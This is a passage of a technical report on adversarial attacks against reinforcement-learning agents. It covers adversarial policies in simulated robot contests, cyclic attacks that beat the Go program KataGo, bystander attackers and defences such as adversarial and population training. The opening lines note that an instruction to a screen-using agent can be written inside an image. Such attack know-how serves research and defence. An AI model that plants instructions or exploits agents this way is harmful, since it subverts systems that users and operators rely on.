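A small ε has a practical purpose here that it lacks for a robot's input. Other users and moderators see the same picture, so an attacker who wants it to stay online has a reason to keep it looking ordinary. It may be simpler, though, to write an instruction to the agent in plain words inside the picture. A perturbation is worth the trouble mainly where a person or a filter would catch the words.

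Feedback between actions and views also works differently on a screen. If the agent clicks the wrong link, the next page may not contain the attacker's picture, and the agent may notice the error and go back. But an agent that presses "send" or "pay" can't undo it with a better choice at the next step, whereas a robot arm that moves the wrong way for one frame has usually done no harm yet. Asking the user to confirm such irreversible actions is a safeguard that works even if nobody detects the perturbation.

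## Adversarial policies in simulated robot contests

Players in a game change what their opponents observe whenever they move, without needing a printed pattern or a laser. *Adversarial Policies* tests whether such moves alone can make a well-trained policy fail. The researchers trained simulated robots to beat one particular opponent at contests such as a penalty shootout. In two of the four contests, the robots learned to win by lying on the ground and moving their limbs, without blocking or touching the opponent. An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make one particular victim fail by acting in an environment they share.

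### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

A *two-player Markov game* is a Markov decision process in which two agents act at the same time. It has a set of states, and each player has a set of actions and a reward function. A rule T(s′|s, a_adv, a_vic) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the adversary takes action a_adv and the victim takes action a_vic. The game is *zero-sum* if one player always loses exactly what the other gains.

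Learning to play such a game is usually difficult because each player's best policy depends on the other's, which is changing too. The difficulty disappears if the victim's weights are fixed, because the victim then counts as part of the environment, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary. Here, though, the adversary's actions are joint movements instead of false observations. The transition probabilities are:

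$$T_{\text{adv}}(s'\,|\,s, a_{\text{adv}}) = \sum_{a_{\text{vic}}} \pi_{\text{vic}}(a_{\text{vic}}\,|\,h(s))\; T(s'\,|\,s, a_{\text{adv}}, a_{\text{vic}})$$

The sum averages over the actions the victim might take. The result is a one-player problem that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on.

Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent re-implementation, does this with a few lines of code. The attacker's program submits a move, and the code asks the victim for its move, runs both in the simulator and returns only the attacker's observation and reward. (Some victims have a memory of earlier observations. That memory then counts as part of the state, and the adversary cannot see it.)

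The attacker may play the opponent's role and may run the victim as often as it likes to observe its actions. It cannot see the victim's weights or internal activations, or directly change its observations. The researchers argue that it is realistic to assume the victim has stopped learning, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it. If the victim keeps learning, the attacker could practise on a substitute. For example, someone planning to attack a self-driving car could buy the same model and periodically reset it to factory settings.

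### The contests and the training

The four contests and the victim policies come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). All four contests take place in a physics simulator.

| Contest | What the victim must do | What the adversary must do | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run across a finish line | Stop the runner | 1 |
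| Kick and Defend | Kick a ball into a goal | Keep the ball out without leaving the goal area | 3 |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the other robot falls | The same | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with a four-legged body | The same | 4 |

Each robot observes the positions and speeds of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the positions of its opponent's joints, but receives no camera images. The opponent's joint positions account for 24 numbers if the opponent has a human-like body and 15 if it is an "ant".

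The victims learned by *self-play*, in which an agent practises against copies of itself or, if the two roles differ, against a partner that is learning at the same time. Bansal and colleagues found that one side could fall too far behind to recover if each agent always faced the newest version of its opponent, so they drew opponents at random from older versions. The victims trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps.

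Each adversary started from random weights and trained with the PPO algorithm for 20 million steps, or 1.5% to 2.9% of the victim's training. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores, not counting the search for training settings, in which the researchers tried 100 random combinations on two of the contests. They trained five adversaries against each victim and reported the best.

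### Winning without standing up

The percentages below are the share of games that the victim's opponent won. For the two contests with several victims, they are for the median victim, except in the last column, which gives the range the researchers report for the contest.

| Contest | Normal opponent | Adversary | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | Under 1% |
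| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | Under 1% |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground at the start and never gets up. The runner has a clear path to the finish line but usually fails to reach it. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground, and the kicker fails to score or sometimes falls over. This result is less impressive because the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker doesn't score, and even a goalkeeper that does nothing wins up to half the games.

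The results in the last column test the alternative explanation that the victims fail against anything unfamiliar. A robot that jerks its joints at random also ends up on the ground in odd positions, and so does one that applies no force at all, yet the runner beats both more than 99% of the time. So the adversary's particular movements matter, and the adversary had to learn them through training. The runner may have practiced against similar fallen opponents, since robots with human-like bodies act at random at the start of training and fall within a few steps.

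Sumo wrestlers lose if they fall, so the adversary could not use the same trick. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the best normal opponents did. A rule change also helped it slightly. Bansal and colleagues had counted a game as a draw if a robot fell before its opponent touched it, but the researchers counted this as a win for the robot still standing.

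In Sumo Ants, the attack failed. The adversary won at most 12% of games against any of the four victims.

The adversary also had the easier role in the two contests where the roles differ, because it only had to make the victim fail. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that early attempts to train an adversarial kicker had worked less well. A kicker has to disable the goalkeeper and then get up and score, and reinforcement learning is poor at finding such two-stage plans.

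### Hiding the adversary from the victim

The adversary might have won for a more ordinary reason, such as lying where the runner would trip over it. To test this, the researchers built a *masked* victim. They left its network unchanged but replaced the numbers describing the opponent's joints with fixed values from a typical starting position, which made the runner behave as if its opponent never moved. They also kept the adversary's policy the same, so only the runner's information about its opponent differed.

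| Blocker in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against the ordinary runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the adversary was hidden from the runner's observations, the runner won 99% of games. It could therefore run past a robot on the ground, and had been losing because of the information it received about where that robot's limbs were. If the adversary had been physically in the way, hiding it would have made the runner do worse, as hiding the normal opponent did. This is the best evidence that the attack works through the victim's observations. Videos of the robot flailing suggest the same thing, but they cannot rule out that the flailing physically obstructs the runner.

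The result is also odd in terms of decision theory. An ideal reasoner never expects to do worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever is useless. The runner could not ignore the opponent's joints, because its network had learned to react to them. Although this reaction helps against a normal blocker, it badly hurts the runner's performance against this one.

The result is less certain in contests other than You Shall Not Pass. *Adversarial Policies* reports a similar trend in them. Safe RL Team reproduced the finding in You Shall Not Pass, where their adversary won 71% of games against the ordinary runner and less than 1% against the masked one. But in the other contests, their masked victims mostly did badly against every kind of opponent.

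The team attributes the disagreement to a detail of the mask. The victims in those contests observe the opponent's position relative to their own, so if a mask holds these numbers fixed, the opponent seems to move with the victim. According to the team, the original mask adjusted the numbers as the victim moved, so that the opponent seemed to stand still. That would explain the disagreement, but the clearest replicated result still rests on one contest, You Shall Not Pass, and on one victim, because that contest has only one trained runner.

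### Possible observations, unusual activations

Everything the victim observes in these contests is accurate. The simulator prevents limbs from passing through each other and limits how far each joint can bend, so a real body of the same shape could adopt any posture the adversary does. Gleave therefore describes the observations as lying "on the manifold of naturally occurring data", unlike the altered images of earlier work.

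However, these observations produce very unusual activations in the victim's network. The researchers recorded the activations of the network's hidden layers, 128 numbers at each step, during play against a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 bell curves, to these numbers and used it to calculate how likely the network's activations were against other opponents. The activations were least likely when the victim played against the adversary.

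The two descriptions are compatible if "natural" means possible rather than typical. *Adversarial Policies* itself says that the observations the adversary creates fall outside the distribution of the victim's training data.

Unusual activations in the victim may be necessary for this kind of attack, but they are not sufficient. Random play produced activations nearly as unlikely as the adversary's, yet it almost never won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even some normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those from random play. One defence the researchers suggest is to switch to a cautious policy when unlikely activations appear, but harmless opponents would also trigger the switch.

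In the interview with Filan, Gleave guessed that the direction a goalkeeper faces may predict which way it will dive, so a kicker may learn to step the other way. If an adversary twists its body far beyond the usual range, this normally sensible response may become so large that the kicker loses its balance. This explanation fits the masking result, but nobody has traced such a response through the network.

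The victims' balance is not poor in general. Bansal and colleagues set a sumo wrestler's observations of its opponent to zero and exposed it to simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. At the lowest wind force tested, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a robot trained only to walk.

### Does the number of dimensions matter?

The linear argument for the fast gradient sign method implies that an attacker who controls more inputs can do more damage with the same small change to each. The researchers expected something similar here, and in sumo the adversary won up to 88% of games when it controlled 24 of the victim's inputs but no more than 12% when it controlled 15.

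But the two versions of sumo also use different bodies. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave told Filan that it stays up even if its joints apply a constant force. A human-like robot has to keep correcting its balance, so a single bad action can bring it down. Bansal and colleagues had already found that an ant moving at random was still a good sumo opponent, whereas a human-like robot moving at random fell over within a few steps. The ants might therefore have resisted the attack equally well if the adversary had controlled 24 inputs. Filan suggested a better test, in which an ant attacks a human-like robot.

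In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) separated the two factors in a different game, Simple Push, where two players move around a plane with two landmarks. Only one player knows which landmark is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The usual attack found no adversarial policy here.

They then added a channel that let each player send one symbol per step to the other. The symbols had no effect on movement or reward, so the best response was to ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or more available symbols and failed with fewer than 25. With 50 symbols, an adversary that knew the target earned almost twice as much reward as a normal opponent in the same role.

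This is better evidence that extra inputs make a victim easier to attack, because the players' bodies and the physics stayed the same. It does not completely isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, however, because the channel also gave the adversary more freedom to act. The adversary can send a symbol without risk, whereas a sumo wrestler that adopts a strange posture may fall and lose.

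All these victims receive their opponent's position as a short list of numbers, which the adversary can change almost directly by moving. *Adversarial Policies* lists this as a limitation. If the victims used a camera, the same movement would change thousands of pixels, but those pixels would also depend on lighting, distance and anything blocking the view.

### Exploitability and Nash equilibrium

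These failures occurred even though the victims had trained through self-play for hundreds of millions of steps against opponents that were trying to beat them. Game theory gives the conditions under which self-play would protect them completely.

Let V(π_vic, π_adv) be the victim's expected return. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's return is −V. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the victim the same return, called the *value* of the game:

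$$v = \max_{\pi_{\text{vic}}} \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} V(\pi_{\text{vic}}, \pi_{\text{adv}}) = \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \max_{\pi_{\text{vic}}} V(\pi_{\text{vic}}, \pi_{\text{adv}})$$

*Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against a learned attacker, states the same equality.

In a zero-sum game, if the victim plays its part of an equilibrium, no opponent can push its return below its equilibrium value v, including opponents unlike any it met in training. An adversary that did so would earn more than −v, the equilibrium opponent's return. The equilibrium opponent could then gain by switching to the adversary's policy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

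The *exploitability* of a policy is the furthest that an opponent can push its return below v:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_{\text{vic}}) = v - \min_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} V(\pi_{\text{vic}}, \pi_{\text{adv}})$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses half its games and wins a quarter against an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.25.

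Sumo Humans is symmetrical, so its value is also 0 on this scale. An adversary that wins 88% of games scores at least 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.76. You Shall Not Pass is harder to judge because its rules may favour blockers, in which case even a perfect runner would lose often. The adversary's 86% win rate does show that the runner and its normal opponent were not at an equilibrium, since a blocker could gain 39 percentage points by changing its policy. The masking test, in which the same network beats the same adversary almost every time, is better evidence that the runner's policy is at fault.

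Safety at equilibrium also depends on the game being zero-sum. If both players can do badly at once, an adversary can lower the victim's return by lowering both players' returns, without exposing any flaw in the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a case in which every victim scored zero because the adversary did not collect coins.

### Why self-play missed the attack

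The victims' original training game was not quite zero-sum. Under the rules of Bansal and colleagues, a blocker in You Shall Not Pass lost 1,000 points if the runner got through. If it stopped the runner, it earned 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was on the ground. *Adversarial Policies* rewarded any successful block, even if the blocker ended on the ground.

With the original rewards, an adversary that won 86% of games lying down would average 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −140 points. The normal blocker, if it was standing whenever it won, would average 0.47 × 1,000 − 0.53 × 1,000 = −60. The attack would therefore have scored worse than ordinary blocking, so the runner's training partners had little incentive to learn it. This makes the runner's weakness less surprising, but it should not reassure developers much, because a real attacker will not share the goals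 of the victim's training partners.

The change in rewards is probably not the whole explanation. In an interview with Filan, Gleave said the researchers also started the attack from a normal, fully trained opponent rather than random weights, and the attack made no further progress. The opponent had reached a local equilibrium, where small changes to its policy did not help, although a very different policy would have won far more often. A competent blocker has to become much worse at blocking before it can become a successful adversary of this kind.

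Self-play can also fail to make steady progress if the game is not *transitive*, meaning that the policies cannot be ranked so that each beats all those below it. Penalty shootouts between people are roughly transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. The policies in You Shall Not Pass form a cycle:

- The adversary beats the ordinary runner in 86% of games.
- The ordinary runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, which wins 47%.
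- The normal blocker beats the masked runner in 78% of games.
- The masked runner beats the adversary in 99% of games.

In such a game, an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent may become weaker against others. Bansal and colleagues had seen a related problem when they trained the victims. Agents that trained for very long played well against their own partners but not against opponents from other training runs. Training several agents together made the human-like sumo wrestlers more robust, but not the ants.

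### Training against the adversary

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave describes training the runner for another 20 million steps, with half the games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to 11%, and the runner became only slightly worse against the normal opponent.

The researchers then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. A new adversary won 88% of games against it, this time by tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner is more robust, since the attacker had to interfere with it physically. The new adversary also won 76% of games against the original runner, according to *Adversarial Policies*. Tripping is a recognisable way to block a runner, so hundreds of millions of steps of self-play had missed a strong conventional strategy as well as a bizarre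 one.

*Defending against adversarial policies* repeated the cycle of defence and attack several times in the same contest. This kept producing new adversaries, including one that dropped quickly onto its back and another that did the splits. Retraining a victim against one adversary at a time may only move it from one local equilibrium to another.

Czempin and Gleave therefore trained victims against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They tested this in Simple Push, with the message channel, and in Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the new adversaries for up to 50 million, so the adversaries had much more training relative to the victims than in the robot contests.

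In Laser Tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform victims trained by ordinary self-play. With further training, they also outperformed victims trained with 80 opponents, but this took almost twice as many steps. In Simple Push, training with two opponents protected victims as much as training with 16, possibly because the game has only a few broad strategies. An adversary in this game had to train for at least as long as the victim had before it could do better than a normal opponent.

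Every opponent in this defence trains for as many steps as the victim, so a population of 80 makes training take 81 times as much computation. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the extra computation may be worthwhile if the owner can limit how often outsiders run the policy, for example by offering it only through an online service that caps requests. An attacker who has a copy of the victim can keep training against it despite such a limit.

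## Later attacks through the environment and what they assume

The simulated robots in the contests were not very good by human standards, so they might have lost only because of their limited skill. The board game Go provides a test of that explanation, because the best programs play it far better than any person. It is also the clearest case of an attack through the environment. The attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, so every observation is a legal position produced by both players' moves.

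### Beating a superhuman Go program

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network takes the board and the recent moves as input, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of its chance of winning. KataGo uses these outputs to search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits*, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

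The move history affects which inputs are realistic. In work from the same year, Lan and co-authors made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. The altered board is possible, but Wang and colleagues object that the history then implies KataGo had just chosen a poor move, which it had not. An attacker who could force a move on KataGo could also simply make it resign.

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. The attacker's own network starts from random weights and trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that loses every game learns little, so training starts against an early, weaker version of KataGo. As the attacker improves, it faces later versions, and then KataGo with more search.

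The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while a few of the adversary's stones remained in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules that KataGo was trained on, those stones meant that the territory earned no points. This failure is close to a bookkeeping error, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

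The researchers then attacked the version with that rule. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the version without the passing rule, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but the adversary still loses to human amateurs.

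People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional win almost every game. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The original adversary was much less effective against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

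The attack was still drawing interest in August 2026, when the Go champion Ke Jie said that deliberately messy, weak-looking play can beat the strongest programs, even when the program starts with nine extra stones, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026).

An ordinary win against KataGo looks quite different. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead.

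### Defences that stop only the known attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the new network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. But the adversary recovered when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks.

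In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. Each row below shows an adversary trained after the defence was in place.

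| Victim | New attack | Attacker's wins | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, with many stones exposed to capture | 81% | 512 |
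| Vision transformer | Cyclic, on a crowded board | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to its cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits. The attack that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won just 4% when the victim had 4,096 visits.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that is not cyclic. KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary then rescues a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the forbidden moves.

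In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Even so, finding a new attack took much less computation than training the victim. The final adversary in that experiment used 26% of its victim's total training computation, and the adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5%.

The vision transformer result is evidence against the explanation that convolutional networks fail on large rings because they judge a group's safety from local patterns. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They reached this view mostly by elimination and did not test it by training a strong Go program with a different method.

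They also had to define robustness for Go, which has no norm ball to test. They proposed three standards. A robust program should avoid game-losing blunders that a person would not make, training an adversary against it should take a lot of compute, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. None of the defended programs met the first standard, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

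### Attackers who are not the opponent

An adversary in Go plays against its victim, so its moves affect the result. Later studies gave the attacker a less direct role.

In Lim and Soh (2022), *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks about on the other side of a road. Neither may cross the road, so the person cannot touch the robot, the boxes or the cart. The robot observes only 12 numbers, which give every position and what the robot and the person are each holding. It therefore observes everything that matters and does not have to interpret a camera image.

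Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who moved at random, then trained three adversaries against each robot. Both kinds of training took 800,000 steps. The robots collected nearly the full reward beside the random person, but the worst adversary lowered a robot's average return by 126%. The return can fall by more than 100% because each step carries a small penalty, and a robot that never finishes is penalized for all 500 steps. Typically, the adversarial person loitered near a corner of the map and the robot froze.

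Some adversaries also worked on robots they had not been trained against, occasionally better than the adversaries trained against those robots. An attacker may therefore be able to train an adversary without access to the victim, by using another policy that learned the same task in the same way.

The person's position is irrelevant to the task, so the robots should have learned to ignore it, but they had not. Training with a person who wandered more widely removed the effect, and every pairing with an adversary then averaged at least 5.27 out of a possible 6. Lim and Soh do not say whether they trained fresh adversaries against these new robots, which matters because in Go, newly trained adversaries beat programs that had been trained to resist earlier ones.

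Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied bystanders in busier environments. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the attacker controls neutral units that take no part in the battle, and in a driving simulator it controls other cars on the road.

These attackers do not know the victims' reward, so they are rewarded instead for damaging the victims and delaying their task. They also see only part of the scene, which makes it hard to tell which moves helped. A separate network with memory therefore estimates a reward for each step, and is trained so that its estimates add up to the result at the end of the episode.

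| Scenario | Victims' success, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

Each driving scenario had three hostile cars, which could block the road as well as confuse the victims. The success rates alone do not separate the harm caused by confusion from the harm caused by blocking.

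The attacker in the Overcooked study described earlier is absent once play begins. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* uses a gradient, much as a pixel attack would, to choose which objects to leave in the kitchen. The attack uses recorded games to estimate how much each permitted object would lower the probability of the policy's usual actions. It then discards changes that often occur in normal play and combines the most harmful of the rest. Objects chosen to attack one agent also harm others, though less.

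To avoid the failure of naive adversarial training, the defended agent first learns to imitate its old behaviour in altered kitchens, then trains there by reinforcement learning. Exact imitation could teach it to ignore the objects, so the method makes the action probabilities it copies less extreme. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11, which leaves the agent more room to change its behaviour later.

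Training with varied partners could not replace training in varied kitchens. Agents trained with varied partners averaged 393 points without an attack and 32 under attack. With the defence added, they averaged 454 points without an attack and 194 under attack.

### Pushing the agent instead of misleading it

An older line of research also uses adversaries that act on the world, but these adversaries interfere with the agent's control. The adversary might push a walking robot's leg or make the floor slipperier while the robot learns to stay upright. The robot's sensors measure the resulting stumble correctly, and even an agent with perfect perception would have to recover from it.

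Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how close the two kinds of attack can be in their mathematics. They start from the agent's estimate V(x) of its future reward and find the small change to the observation x that lowers it fastest:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x) \rVert}$$

An observation attack shows the agent x′ without changing the environment. Schott and co-authors instead change the simulator so that its true state matches x′. The agent then sees its situation accurately, but the situation is worse. They note that the new state is valid but may be unreachable in the original environment. In this report's terms, the observation is possible but need not be attainable. Unreachable states are acceptable in training, which aims to prepare the agent for conditions the simulator lacks, but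 they make the method a poor model of an attacker.

These adversaries also need a limit on their strength, just as pixel attackers need an ε, because a strong enough push can make a robot fall even when its policy has made no mistake. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) sets a different maximum force for each simulated body and lowers it for the more sensitive ones, whose policies would otherwise collapse.

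### What these attackers are allowed to do

The case against pixel attacks was that few real attackers could carry them out. Attacks through the environment deserve the same scrutiny because, although they don't require write access to the agent's observations, they rely on other assumptions that are generous to the attacker.

| Attack | Access to the victim | What the attacker's reward measures |
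|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Go | Runs its network on any position | The victim's defeat |
| Lim and Soh | Practises beside it, or beside a similar robot | The victim's reward, with the sign reversed |
| Peng and colleagues | Practises beside it and learns how each episode ended | Damage and delay |
| *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* | Knows its weights | No reward; a gradient picks the objects |

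All four attacks assume that the victim stays fixed while the attacker prepares. This is reasonable for Go, since anyone can download KataGo and play against it at home, but much less so for a car. Peng and colleagues needed about 2 million training episodes on one StarCraft map, and 18 million with a more conventional reward. If each attempt against a real car took 30 seconds, 2 million attempts would take almost two years of continuous driving, which the attacker probably couldn't do without the owner noticing.

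The attacker therefore needs a simulator with a copy of the victim inside it. Go is again the easy case because its rules define the whole environment, so a computer can simulate it exactly. A driving simulator only approximates tyres, sensors and other road users, so a manoeuvre that depends on how the victim reacts to a small movement may fail on a real road. None of the attacks in the table has been shown to work on a physical machine.

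Some later methods need less training or less access to the target policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a multi-agent policy fails, without training an adversary. This saves a developer work, but it helps an attacker only if the attacker can create those situations.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with no access to the victim's network. The attacker learns a model of the victim by watching it, and a language model writes the attacker's reward function and revises it over several rounds. However, the attacker can see everything the victim observes. This is a weaker assumption than being able to change those observations, but another driver would have only a rough idea of what a car's sensors report.

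Their attacker succeeded in 85% of games of You Shall Not Pass, compared with 51% for the method of *Adversarial Policies*. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because in all three robot contests the new method's success rates (85%, 91% and 65%) are within two percentage points of those *Adversarial Policies* originally reported for its own method. The older method may have had too little training or tuning in the new comparison. In three driving tasks, for which there are no original figures, success rose from about 30% to between 54% and 60%.

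The zero-sum assumption makes training simple, but real attackers usually have something to lose too. For example, a driver who causes a crash may be hurt in it. Peng and colleagues drop the assumption in one sense, by basing the attackers' reward on damage and delay instead of the victim's reward, but the attackers are still not penalized for damage to themselves.

Most of these attacks also don't penalize the attacker for behaving oddly. A person who lies down in front of a delivery robot attracts attention, and an operator could take over. Jiang and colleagues mention a 2024 method that keeps the attacker's behaviour close to normal to avoid detection. Their own method gives the attacker extra reward for small changes in the victim's observations that cause large changes in its actions. These small changes resemble the perturbations in a pixel attack, except that the attacker has to produce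 them by moving.

A defence could deny the attacker a fixed target by updating the victim while the attacker is still learning to exploit it, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) tries a contest of this sort, with coding agents revising attacks and defences in turn for eight generations in simulations of a self-driving car and a walking humanoid. Some defences adapted successfully, some attacks kept getting through, and attackers began to target the new defences. Each robot had only one run, so it is too early to say which side such a contest favours.

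### Misread positions and poor plans

The victim of one of these attacks may see the position correctly but follow a bad plan, which is how people usually lose at Go. The term "adversarial" suggests that the victim misperceives something, but a defence that improves perception would not help a policy that plans badly.

KataGo's own win estimates are the best evidence that it misevaluates positions in Go. In games it loses to the cyclic attack, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An alarm based on this estimate would therefore sound too late, although a human amateur can see the danger much earlier.

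Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on a cyclic position with those on a position where a one-stone difference broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Training against the attack had changed the same parts. This suggests that the network handles rings differently from other groups, but it does not prove that those parts cause the blunder.

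Other evidence points to limited look-ahead. More search reduces every attack's success rate, in some cases almost to zero. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board* suggests that the gift attack and one of the later cyclic attacks delay the collapse until it lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. That would explain why those attacks weaken against longer searches, but not why the attack with the larger ring still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because KataGo's search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges a doomed ring as safe, the search may never closely examine the moves that capture it.

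In the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one participant asks whether KataGo almost has the right concept, with a bug or two that training could fix, or has a huge number of such errors. The later attacks make the first possibility less likely. Most were new versions of the same ring, which people find no harder to defend against than the old one, so KataGo seems to have learned particular rings rather than the general idea.

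Masking the opponent, as in the robot contests, would be less informative in Go. The test can show that a victim is harmed by its reaction to what it sees only if the victim can do its task without the hidden information. It worked in You Shall Not Pass because the runner could reach the line without knowing where a fallen robot's limbs were. But a Go player that cannot see the opponent's stones will play badly whether or not it had been misreading them.

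Lim and Soh's robots meet that condition, and the road already rules out physical interference, so the freezing must come from the robot's response to what it observes. The driving attacks are a mixed case. A tester could let the hostile cars carry on as before but feed the victim observations of ordinary traffic in their place. If the victim then drove safely, its reactions had been the problem. If it crashed more often, the cars had been real obstacles that it needed to see. For an adversary that pushes a robot's leg, hiding the adversary would change little, because the force acts on the leg either way. (All of these tests need write access, which a developer has even if an attacker does not.)

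For Go, a better test would be to change the player instead of the observation. A strong human could take over KataGo's side at different points in a losing game. If the human could still save the ring when KataGo was confident and about to blunder, KataGo had misjudged a position it could have won. If the game was already lost by then, the mistake came earlier, and the human would have to take over sooner to find it.
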